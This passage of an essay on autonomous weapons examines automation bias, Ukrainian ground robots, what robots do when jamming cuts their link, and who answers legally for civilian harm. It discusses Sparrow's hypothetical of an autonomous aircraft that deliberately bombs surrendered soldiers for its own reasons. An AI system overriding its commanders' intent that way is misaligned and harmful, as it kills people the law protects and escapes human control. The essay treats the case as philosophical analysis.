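The number of seconds is therefore disputed, and the Israeli military has not published records that would settle it. But the alternative explanation does not make the individual approval more important. If commanders chose in advance how confident the system had to be, they also chose roughly how many mistakes to accept. An officer who then checked a name against that threshold was applying their decision rather than making a considered judgment about each strike. This may be defensible as a bounded order, though it is harder to defend when the targets are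 people than when they are radars.

### Mistakes without a machine's advice

People also misidentify targets when no machine has misled them. In the drone experiments, participants got 28 and 35 percent of their first answers wrong, before the robot gave its assessment. The cadets at West Point misclassified nearly a quarter of their practice aircraft, even with no time limit.

Crews sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More freedom to reject the system's output would not have saved the passengers.

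Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. This is a fair complaint about some critics. The right comparison is between real operators working alone and the same operators working with the machine. Operators can do worse with the machine than alone, as Holbrook's participants did.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute, former Army Ranger Ramos (2026) describes such a failure. Ramos was leading a platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

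Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants people to decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgment, which AI structurally lacks no matter how much data it has. Autonomous weapons may work in simpler places, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

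The story supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. It shows an experienced leader making a terrible mistake despite having good information, and it describes a plausible way for a machine to help. It cannot show that a machine would have done worse, or that no machine could ever do better. The distinction between simple and cluttered settings is more persuasive, and it fits how armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons so far.

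### Remedies and their tests

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, draw on accidents with cars, airliners and air defences and recommend better training, design and processes. The American directive already requires training and understandable controls. The evidence that particular measures would improve decisions on targets is thin:

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Main gap |
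|---|---|---|
| Training | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians | No random assignment to training |
| Making people think before they see the advice | Reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task | No comparable test on targeting |
| Showing how well tested the system is | Cadets relied more on a well-tested adviser | A reliable system can still be wrong about this target |
| Requiring a second source | Participants did better where they could check the picture | Different tasks, and two sources can share an error |
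| Setting a minimum review time | Unlimited time did not prevent overtrust in the drone task | No comparison with a shorter limit |

Experience alone does not reliably keep operators from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had not reported. Training should probably include practice with a system that fails in realistic ways, so that operators learn to recognize its errors.

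The popular idea of asking operators for their own answer first may not stop them from deferring to the AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the AI gives its view, but their participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. An early answer seems to protect people only if they have some evidence to support it. Adding explanations to the interface can also increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI, according to research that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite.

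A second source helps only if it can be wrong independently of the first. Ramos had three sources, but the snipers and machine gunners may have expected to see an enemy because of the intercepts. A drone's video is a weak check on the example robot if the same recognition software labels the images from both. A rule requiring a second source would have to specify that it come from a different sensor and that someone interpret it without seeing the first label.

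A minimum review time would at least stop operators from approving strikes within a few seconds. It would work badly against incoming missiles, and an operator could spend the required time looking only at the same label. It is more promising when combined with a cap on proposals, because the operator would then have both the time to review each one and a reason to do so.

None of the experiments tested freedom to refuse, since participants could reject the advice without risking their careers. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the best-known refusal, by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. Keating warns against assuming that a human in the loop will always prevent disaster. Petrov could act on his doubt partly because the decision was his.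 US Army War College Press (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement, rather than focusing on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Such a definition could state that an operator may refuse any proposal without first proving that the software is wrong. Researchers could test this rule in an exercise by telling half the operators that it applies and the other half that commanders will review every refusal, then showing both groups the same planted errors.

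## Whether the division survives jamming and speed

An operator can refuse a robot's proposal only if the proposal arrives in time. An enemy can block it by jamming the radio link, and a fast attack can be over before anyone answers. Some people conclude that armies will have to let machines fire without human approval, regardless of their current rules. Others think armies can get most of what they need by automating movement and guidance while people still select the targets.

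The prediction that machines will fire without a person deciding rests mainly on competition. If one side's robots stop shooting when the enemy jams them and the other side's keep shooting, commanders on the losing side will want robots that keep shooting too. The pressure is greater when an army has far more robots than operators, because people cannot then consider every shot.

The reply is that a robot needs its link mostly for tasks other than decisions on force. Steering it by hand requires a working link for hours, but approving a target might require one for only a minute. A robot that drives itself could cross a jammed stretch of road and ask for a decision where the signal returns, and a guided weapon could finish an attack on a target that someone chose before the jamming began. However, the robot is usually close to the enemy when it needs approval, and jamming is likely to be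 worst there. The war in Ukraine offers the most evidence on how much that matters.

### What ground robots do in Ukraine

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026). The monthly number rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. Units log the missions in the Delta battlefield system, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verify them. Verification matters because units earn points for verified missions and can spend them on equipment.

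The ministry's total leaves out mines and combat, and the best figures for these come from individual organisations. The National Guard's figures come from a Ukrainian news digest, h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026).

| Type of mission | Latest figure | Whose robots |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and evacuation together | 203,019 missions, January to November 2026 | All forces |
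| Supply | Nearly 6,200 tonnes | National Guard |
| Evacuation | 499 soldiers | National Guard |
| Mine laying | 143,000 mine and engineering obstacles | National Guard |
| Mine clearing | Outside the ministry's count | – |
| Armed tasks | 2 percent of tasks | 3rd Assault Brigade |

If the brigade's 2 percent held for the whole country, robots would have carried out roughly 4,000 armed missions in those eleven months. That is only a guess. The brigade was an early user of armed robots, which would make the estimate too high, but the share may also have grown since the brigade reported it.

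Mine laying belongs closer to the use of force than its usual label of "engineering" suggests, because no operator approves the later explosion. The National Guard's figure also includes other obstacles, so the number of mines is unknown, but they may well be the most numerous weapons in the table that act without a person's approval.

Armed robots have taken on more tasks since late 2024. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Mick Ryan, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi that December, in which dozens of ground robots and small attack drones watched the area, cleared mines and fired machine guns. All the vehicles needed human operators. Ryan believes such machines are now changing land combat and points to Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian campaign around Lyman that the armed forces revealed in September 2026. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield*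 (2026), by David Kirichenko and a former American special operations soldier, describes robots in that campaign penetrating enemy lines and clearing the way for infantry. In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Kirichenko adds that some robots carry attack drones to a launch point near the front and others draw fire as decoys.

These attacks do not always work. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reports that Russian drones defeated that assault. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), written in April before Vivaldi became public, predicted that ground robots would continue to have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future. The mission counts since then fit that prediction, but they cannot measure how much a few hundred armed robots contributed to Vivaldi's success.

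### Who steers and who fires

Washington Monthly (2026) describes a night with NC-13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's strike unit. Three small robots packed with explosives set out for a Russian bunker about 50 kilometres from the command centre. Three operators steered them with joysticks over Starlink satellite internet, while a commander called out turns and a navigator helped. After about five hours, when the robots were a few kilometres short of the bunker, a Russian drone hit two of them, and the explosion destroyed the third.

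Five people worked all night to drive three robots at a fast walking pace. Ukraine aims for 50,000 ground robots a year and is already struggling to recruit soldiers, so driving is the obvious function to automate even without jamming.

Ukrainian units have begun to do this. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, November 2026) reports that a robot covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering. Troops had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones during the drive. Having to scan the route first is a limitation when shelling keeps changing the ground. It may not last long, because the American agency DARPA has developed driving software that needs neither GPS nor a mapped route.

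Operators still control firing in the accounts below, while software helps with finding and aiming. NC-13 also held a stretch of the front for 45 days with a machine gun on a robotic cart, which operators controlled by radio from a shelter two and a half miles back. Thermal cameras on newer armed robots help operators detect people at longer range, according to the Lowy Institute, and the robot that landed on the Kinburn Spit had AI-assisted targeting.

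Ukraine's purchasing rules support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In August 2026 the state began buying supply robots and strike robots to detailed military specifications. Both kinds must allow remote control and send the operator video and data on their condition, as InternetUA's *Роботи замість людей* (2026) reports. A robot could meet those requirements and still have a mode in which it fires by itself.

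Armies also have ways to maintain the link between operator and robot. Both sides in Ukraine steer some aerial drones through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, though the discarded cable litters the ground and can tangle a robot. Satellite links have let operators work much farther from the front. If an army has tried neither, its claim that jamming forced it to let machines select targets is weak.

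### What each function should do when the link fails

Someone has to decide before a mission what the robot will do if it loses contact with its operator. It can stop, return, continue on its route, or continue to a target that a person has already chosen.

Stopping is the simplest choice and keeps the robot from wandering into a village or a minefield, but it also puts the robot in danger. Washington Monthly describes a "kill zone" 20 miles wide where almost nothing the enemy spots from the air survives more than a few minutes.

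A jammed robot can return to where the signal last worked, or to base. This saves the vehicle, but the soldiers waiting for water get none. The robot can also lead a watching drone to the people at the other end of the route.

Continuing along the route after losing contact makes most sense when the robot is carrying a casualty. Bidochko describes a robot sent to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026, along a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The journey was about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. A drone struck the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. Bidochko does not say what the robot did during the interruption. If it had been set to wait for a signal and the signal had not returned, the soldier might have died aboard.

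The table gives defaults that would suit the example robot. They are suggestions, since armed forces seldom publish these settings.

| Function | When the link fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies | Continue on a known route, otherwise return | A mistake mostly costs cargo |
| Evacuating a casualty | Continue towards medical care | Waiting may kill the patient |
| Relaying radio traffic | Move back to where the signal last worked | A relay without a signal is useless |
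| Watching an area | Keep recording and report later | Recording commits nobody to an attack |
| Laying mines | Stop laying | Nobody can warn it that people have moved into the area |
| Firing, no target selected | Hold fire | No person has decided to attack |
| Firing, target selected | Continue only if the strike is moments away | The decision soon goes out of date |

The American directive of 2012 already had a rule for the last two rows. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it was not allowed to select and engage any target that an operator had not previously selected. The current directive's definition has the same effect.

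Attacking a chosen target without a data link is an established technique. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it strikes, could pursue a selected target after losing the link. Operators gave up control only for the final dive.

How well the technique protects people depends on the weapon's speed. A munition diving at 180 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 10 seconds, and little can change on the ground in that time. A ground robot full of explosives, moving at 6 kilometres an hour, takes five minutes. The operator's choice of target would be the same, but in those five minutes a family could reach the bunker or the soldiers inside could surrender. A slow robot therefore needs a stricter rule than a fast munition, such as stopping at a set distance until an operator approves the attack again.

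### Three drones and the evidence about who chose

The problem arose earlier with aerial drones, and Just Security discusses three cases that people often cite as proof that machines already choose their own targets.

| Case | Who selected the targets | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Ukrainian operators, on their screens | Fairly well, though details of the software's part are less certain |
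| V2U, from February 2025 | Reportedly the drone itself | Ukrainian intelligence describes the capability; proof for particular strikes is lacking |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, reported in 2021 | Disputed | A UN report suggests autonomous use; the maker disputes it |

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small four-rotor drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups. Each drone could then adjust its flight path after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and explode on impact. If the drones chose only among aircraft in the selected groups, they would be semi-autonomous under the American directive. A drone that picked an aircraft outside its group would have been autonomous for that attack, and Just Security's description does not rule this out.

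Spiderweb is good evidence that an army can keep attacking after it loses the link to its drones, without letting them select the targets. But the conditions were favourable, because parked aircraft are plainly military and do not move, so a decision to strike them stays valid for a long time. Trucks on a road near the front would have made the operators' job much harder.

Russia's V2U drone is the best evidence that the division does not survive jamming. Its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Ukrainian intelligence has a motive to portray a Russian weapon as lawless, but it can also examine drones that come down on Ukrainian territory. Even if the software has this capability, a crew might not have used it on a given day, because they might have assigned the drone a particular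 vehicle before launch.

A 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war described government forces attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, that had no data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to perform the precision strikes. The missing data connection doesn't show who is right, because both a Spiderweb drone pursuing its assigned bomber and a V2U searching for any truck would fly without one. An investigator would need to know what the operator had entered before the connection ended.

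The cases suggest that at least one army may have chosen to let machines select targets, though they do not show that jamming forces an army to do so. That army's opponents will feel pressure to do the same.

### The test at Fort Knox

On October 15, 2026, DARPA tested the division of functions with four self-driving vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. U.S. European Command had asked whether robots could go ahead of troops and find the enemy.

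The Taiwanese site Yam News reports that an operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the team of four vehicles to investigate. One vehicle climbed a hill while the others waited. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that the lead vehicle detected a possible target halfway up and stopped abruptly. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away.

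The vehicles drove and detected by themselves, but a human operator controlled the strike and could review what they had found before deciding whether to launch an explosive drone. Jason Gregory, a DARPA official, told reporters that the vehicles would not fire until a human gave the order, and Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that an operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

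The stop on the hill is the most useful part of the design. The vehicle waited when it detected something, so the operator could decide what to do before the robots had closed in. This works only for what the software detects, and a vehicle that failed to detect a hidden gun would have driven on.

The demonstration shows that the division is technically possible with current equipment. It is much weaker evidence that the division would survive jamming, since a simulated enemy on an army range has no reason to attack the link as a real one would. DARPA planned further tests with soldiers in December, and a useful one would cut the link just after the lead vehicle stopped. If the team could hold its position, withdraw to where the signal returned and send its pictures, it would have found the enemy while people kept the decision to fire. Keeping a person in charge means accepting that the target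 might be gone by then.

### When there is no time to ask

Speed is a harder problem than jamming, because even a perfect link does not help an operator who has only one second to decide. But the time available varies a great deal between targets. The robots on NC-13's night mission took five hours to approach a fixed bunker, and a commander could have consulted a lawyer during most of that time.

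The drone that destroyed the convoy came much faster. A gun that fired at incoming drones without waiting for approval might have saved the convoy, and its target would have been a machine. The American directive already exempts some supervised weapons of this kind from senior review. The strongest cases for automatic fire are therefore mostly for defense against objects, and an army can accept them without letting a robot choose which people to shoot.

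A firefight between a robot and soldiers falls between these cases. A soldier who steps out of a trench with a rocket launcher may need only a few seconds to destroy the robot. An army that waits for approval will lose some robots, but it can often accept these losses, which is the reason for sending robots. After the three NC-13 robots blew up, the officer in charge of them said, "We can afford to lose them." This argument fails when the robot is covering soldiers who would die if it waited, or carrying a wounded soldier.

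Bar, the unit's deputy commander, cites speed as a reason to leave firing to people rather than machines, saying that combat requires "real-time human perceptions and instant reactions" and that only a man can pull the trigger. The point about reactions is weak, since machines already react faster than people. The point about perception is stronger, because a quick reaction is of little use if the scene has been misunderstood.

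The number of robots per operator may weaken the division more than speed does. Automatic driving would free some of an operator's attention for approving the use of force, but it would also tempt commanders to give each operator more robots.

### Surrender to a robot

In the summer of 2025, NC-13 used attack drones and ground robots to capture a Russian position with almost no infantry. According to Washington Monthly, the machines attacked a dugout until the soldiers inside waved a cardboard sign asking to surrender. Drone operators watched on camera as the men came out, and a Ukrainian soldier approached only once they were lying on the ground.

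The machines drove, flew, exploded and sent back video, and none of these functions looks like a legal judgment. But once the men clearly surrendered, the law protected them from attack, so someone had to read the sign and stop the next robot. The video feed, which would normally count as a harmless support function, made this possible.

If jamming had cut the video after the first explosion, the next robot, following the rule "continue to a target already chosen", would have gone into the dugout. The dugout would still have been the target the operator had chosen, but the fighters inside would by then have been trying to surrender. At walking pace, the robot would have spent minutes carrying out a decision that was no longer valid. The best reason to treat an occupied bunker differently from a parked bomber is that the people inside can try to surrender after the operator has chosen the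 target.

A rule that robots must stop short of an occupied position when they lose their video would let defenders protect themselves by jamming. But the jamming would also block the only way anyone could see them surrender, so soldiers who wanted to give up would have a reason to turn the jammer off. Until they did, the attacker could still use weapons that reach the position soon after a person last checked it, or send the robot back for a new decision.

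Software could help recognise surrender without having authority to fire. Current AI can read a cardboard sign, and a robot that lost its link could hold back whenever it detected raised hands, a white cloth or people lying down. It would make some mistakes, and an enemy could exploit it by pretending to surrender. The decision is harder when one man waves a surrender sign while another reaches for a rifle. The software should then stop and leave the decision to a person, because it is better to risk losing the robot's cargo or gun than to mistakenly kill people the law protects.

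The duty also applies to robots that carry no weapon. Suppose the example robot is delivering water when two enemy soldiers step out of the trees with their hands up. The robot cannot capture or shoot them, but its operator has seen them surrender, and the platoon's mortar may be about to fire on those trees. The operator needs a way to reach the mortar crew at once, which the unit may not have provided if it treats the robot's camera only as a driving aid.

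## Who answers for harm when functions are split between people and machines

Suppose the operator cannot reach the mortar crew, and the mortar kills both soldiers after they have surrendered to the water-carrying robot. An inquiry might blame the operator, the crew, the officer who planned the radio network, or the army that treated the robot's camera as only a driving aid. Dividing functions between people and machines makes such cases more common, because each person controls only part of what happens. Liability depends on which function failed, what each person knew and which body of law applies, so it can be very different for a driving accident and a mistaken shot, even with the same robot and operator.

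### When the robot's driving kills someone

The example robot is carrying water to a forward position at dusk. It drives itself along a farm road while its operator watches it and two others. A man on a bicycle comes out of a side track, the software classifies him as a bush, and the robot hits and kills him.

This is probably not an attack in law, because nobody was using violence against an enemy. The war crimes of attacking civilians and causing them excessive incidental harm therefore do not apply. If the robot had been carrying explosives to an enemy bunker, driving would have been part of an attack.

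The army still owed the cyclist constant care. National criminal law, military discipline and civil claims may also apply, and these can deal with carelessness as well as intent. For each of the people involved, and for the state, liability would require something different:

- The operator would have had to see the cyclist in time to stop the robot, or neglect the screen. An operator who was watching another robot, as ordered, did neither.
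- The commander would have had to know, or have good reason to know, that people used the road at that hour or that the robot had failed to stop for someone before. Giving one operator too many robots to watch could also be negligent.
- The developer would have had to supply defective software or skip tests that a careful company would have run, such as whether the software recognises cyclists at dusk.
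- Procuring officials would have had to accept the robot without those tests, or ignore bad results. They would be more likely to face discipline than prosecution.
- The state would have had to breach its duty of constant care, for instance by having no procedure for keeping robots away from busy roads. Nobody needs to have intended harm.

A negligence claim against the developer does not require criminal intent, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out. But Human Rights Watch (2015) identifies the immunity of military contractors and loopholes in product liability law as obstacles to suing manufacturers.

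The family's best chance is probably a claim against the state. The US Foreign Claims Act lets the American military compensate people abroad for harm its forces cause, and claims from Iraq and Afghanistan included ordinary road accidents. The Act excludes harm from combat, so lawyers could argue over whether a supply run to a front-line position counts as combat. NATO's agreement on visiting forces also gives injured people in a host country a way to seek civil damages. A family in enemy territory may in practice have no way to claim compensation.

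### When the software mistakes a van for a military truck

The robot now has its machine gun and is watching a crossroads. Its recognition software labels a baker's van as a military truck. The operator has no other information, believes the label and approves fire, and the baker dies.

This is an attack, and whoever decided on it had to do everything feasible to verify the target. Failing to do so breaches the law of war, but it is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the relevant crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, whereas the operator meant to hit a military truck.

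Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, discusses an almost identical example from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in which a soldier attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". An honest mistake removes the intent that the crime requires, and the Rome Statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable. The separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack does not apply either, since it requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and the operator thought no civilian was there. It may therefore be that no one committed a war crime in killing the baker.

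Suppose instead that the operator sees bread racks through the van's window, suspects that the label is wrong and approves anyway. This is recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk, whereas negligence means missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

| What the operator thought | War crime under the Rome Statute? | War crime under Additional Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the van was civilian | Yes | Yes |
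| Suspected it and fired anyway | Probably not | Yes, because someone died |
| Never considered it, but should have | No, though discipline is possible | No, though discipline is possible |
| Had good reason to trust the label | No | No |

The Rome Statute and Additional Protocol I treat recklessness differently. The Rome Statute normally requires "intent and knowledge". According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the International Criminal Court declined in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who merely foresee a harm and accept the risk. Additional Protocol I requires a person to act "wilfully", which the Red Cross's commentary reads as including recklessness. A national court that applies the Protocol's standard could therefore convict an operator whom the International Criminal Court would acquit. The United States, Russia and China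 have not joined the Rome Statute.

Accepting recklessness would solve only part of the problem. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague examined attacks with semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice. According to the institute's summary, even a lower standard of intent would not be met in most of these scenarios, partly because automation changes the conditions in which people think. A reckless person has to be aware of the risk, but a target label presented as certain can hide it, and automation bias makes this more likely.

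In the 2025 article, Bo expects the law to shift its focus from direct intent to what a user could foresee and understand. Training records and test results would then matter a great deal. If instructors had told the operator that the software mistakes one van in ten for a truck, "I trusted the label" would be a much weaker defence.

An operator might also realise the mistake after approving fire and fail to press the stop button. The Asser Institute describes Bo's example, in which an autonomous weapon programmed to attack military targets such as tanks attacks a bus full of civilians. Bo thinks failures to supervise will become the main human contribution to unlawful attacks as machines do more of the work. However, Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person seems able to commit a crime by doing nothing only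 if the crime is defined by its result. Additional Protocol I defines its crimes by death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute defines them by the act of directing or launching the attack. Someone who watched the robot turn its gun on the bus and did nothing might therefore be guilty under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute.

People further from the shot are even harder to convict. A developer who deliberately made the software mislabel civilian vans could be guilty of a war crime committed through an innocent operator, but a developer who merely trained it badly would not be. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta's argument that officials who approved the robot could be criminally responsible for a serious violation of the duty to review new weapons under Article 36, if that duty also binds the individuals who carry out the review. A clear example would be an official who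 saw the software fail on vans and hid the results. This is only a proposal, though, and officials today are more likely to damage their careers than to go to prison.

### What a commander must have known

A commander who ordered the shot knowing the van was civilian would be directly guilty. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also covers commanders who fail to control their forces. Prosecutors have to prove that:

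1. forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the court can try;
2. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
3. the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
4. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation.

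A commander can be liable under Article 28 only if someone else committed a crime. This limits its use as a way around the strict rule on intent, even though its "should have known" standard is close to negligence. Rethinking SLIC notes that a robot has no guilty mind, so there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. The same problem arises if an operator honestly believed the label. The cyclist's death doesn't qualify either, because it was not a war crime.

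Article 28 becomes more useful if the mistake keeps happening. Suppose the platoon's robots hit three vans in a month, and after the second an operator reports that the software cannot tell vans from trucks. Another operator who has read the report and still fires based only on the software's label has a much weaker claim to an honest mistake. A commander who received the report and left the software in use could not plausibly claim ignorance. It is therefore easier under the law to punish people for failing to respond to a known fault than for the first accident.

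### What the state owes

States are the easiest to hold responsible, at least in theory. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Zigane (2026) explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that armed forces are part of the state, so their use of AI is attributable to it in the ordinary way. Nobody has to prove what the operator was thinking or find the engineer who wrote the faulty code.

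The baker's family would still need to show a breach. They might argue that the army could have sent a drone for a closer look, or given the operator a second camera. If the army failed to take feasible steps to verify the target, the state owes full reparation. Lawyers disagree about whether the army broke the law if it did everything feasible and made a reasonable mistake.

Violations are harder to attribute to a state that gives the robot to an armed group. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state had effective control of the operation, while the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal accepted overall control of the group as enough, such as helping to plan its military actions. Zigane prefers the overall control test for AI, because it is very difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation when software obscures who decided what. A state that supplies another state's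 army can also share responsibility if it knows the circumstances that make the conduct unlawful and intends its aid to help that conduct.

Any state may complain of serious breaches of the law of war, because states owe their duties under that law to the whole international community. States can respond by suspending arms exports or cutting off digital services, but Zigane finds that alliances and trade make them reluctant. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and individuals cannot sue there.

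Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The United States contested the court's jurisdiction and in 1996 settled for $61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting fault. The settlement is good evidence that a state may pay even if no court convicts anyone. But it took eight years and a lawsuit by a government, which has far more leverage than a single victim's family.

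### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Better statutes would not remove a problem that the philosopher Robert Sparrow raised nearly twenty years ago. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned, and it has its own reasons, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow argues that nobody could justly answer for this:

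1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. We owe this to the people killed and to their relatives, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon acts on its own internal states and learns from experience, so neither its programming nor its orders fully determine what it does.
3. People cannot fairly answer for actions that they could neither control nor predict.
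4. The programmers are therefore not responsible, unless they were negligent, and beyond some degree of autonomy neither is the commander.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because responsibility requires that we could punish it, and punishment requires that it could suffer.
6. Since nobody can justly answer for what the weapon does, using it is unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to bear the blame. An army can still name a commander as responsible, but Sparrow thinks this risks punishing that officer unfairly.

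The example robot does not fit the second premise. Its software made an error that engineers could have measured beforehand, and the robot did not choose to kill a baker for reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that a commander can answer for an unreliable weapon, much as for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow also thinks that requiring human approval avoids the dilemma for some time, although armies will come under pressure to drop that requirement.

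However, Sparrow says a version of the problem remains when people make the final decision but rely on a machine's interpretation, as when a fighter pilot's display marks aircraft as friend or foe. The operator who approved fire on the van was in much the same position. For ordinary recognition software, then, Sparrow is right to ask who decided, but the conclusion that nobody can answer for the harm is much less convincing.

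### Answers to the gap

Several philosophers argue that the people in charge do have control. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that they can be morally responsible because they are in command. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) argues that programmers also have control, because they decide when and how a weapon learns and can predict enough of its behaviour. The French ethics committee's rule that machines should learn only between missions would strengthen programmers' control.

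This reply works well for both of the example robot's accidents. Somebody chose the farm road, the hour and the number of robots per operator, and somebody accepted software that confuses vans with trucks. It supports moral blame better than a murder charge, though, because choosing to run a modest risk differs from choosing to kill.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A general who had to sign for every death a robot might cause would probably question the test results closely. But signing would not give the general control over the robot, so Sparrow's worry about unfair punishment remains. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that responsibility is not the crucial moral question.

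Heller replies that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without anyone going to prison, so a gap in responsibility matters only if robots make it larger. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. In an air strike, the analyst can blame pressure from the commander, who can blame the analyst's file. When AI is used, data labellers, programmers and testers can also blame someone else. Heller is right about the comparison, but the existing gap is a poor reason to leave one in systems that use AI.

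#### Designing control so that someone can answer

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) treats the responsibility gap as an engineering problem and sets two conditions for control.

Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. One example of failure is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies well, until researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. The robot may have made a similar error with the van. If most military trucks in the training pictures stood on dirt tracks, the software would mistake a van on a dirt track for a truck. The robot would then have been finding vehicles on dirt instead of the military vehicles the operator wanted to hit.

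The "tracing" requirement is that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. The comparison is with a drunk driver, who may be incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Operators likewise have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible, and if the operator could not have known about a flaw, responsibility may move back to the designers.

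For the example robot, this would mean that no platoon could use the recognition software until a named person had seen its error rates for local vehicles and accepted them. This practical rule would have prompted someone to ask about vans, but it doesn't by itself make anyone legally liable. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) is compatible with the rule. It holds that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that a user's intent must stay closely connected to the result.

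#### Making states pay without proof of fault

A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation, as opposed to a crime, which leads to punishment. In *War Torts* (2022), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof points out that international law gives civilians no individual remedy for the harm they suffer in war, and that nobody is liable for harm that was unintended and lawful. Crootof proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause, whether or not they broke the law.

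Many countries already treat blasting with explosives this way. A company that damages a neighbour's house has to pay, however careful it was, because it chose to do something dangerous. Under Crootof's scheme, the cyclist's family and the baker's family would both have a claim without having to show whether a sensor, an engineer or an operator was at fault. An army that paid for every van it hit by mistake would also have a financial reason to fix the software.

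No-fault compensation best meets the two families' needs, but it leaves other needs unmet. Human Rights Watch objected to it in 2015 because money does not establish who was to blame. A rich state might also treat the payments as a running cost. States would have to agree to the scheme, although many already make voluntary payments to civilians without accepting liability. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

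### Blame for the nearest person

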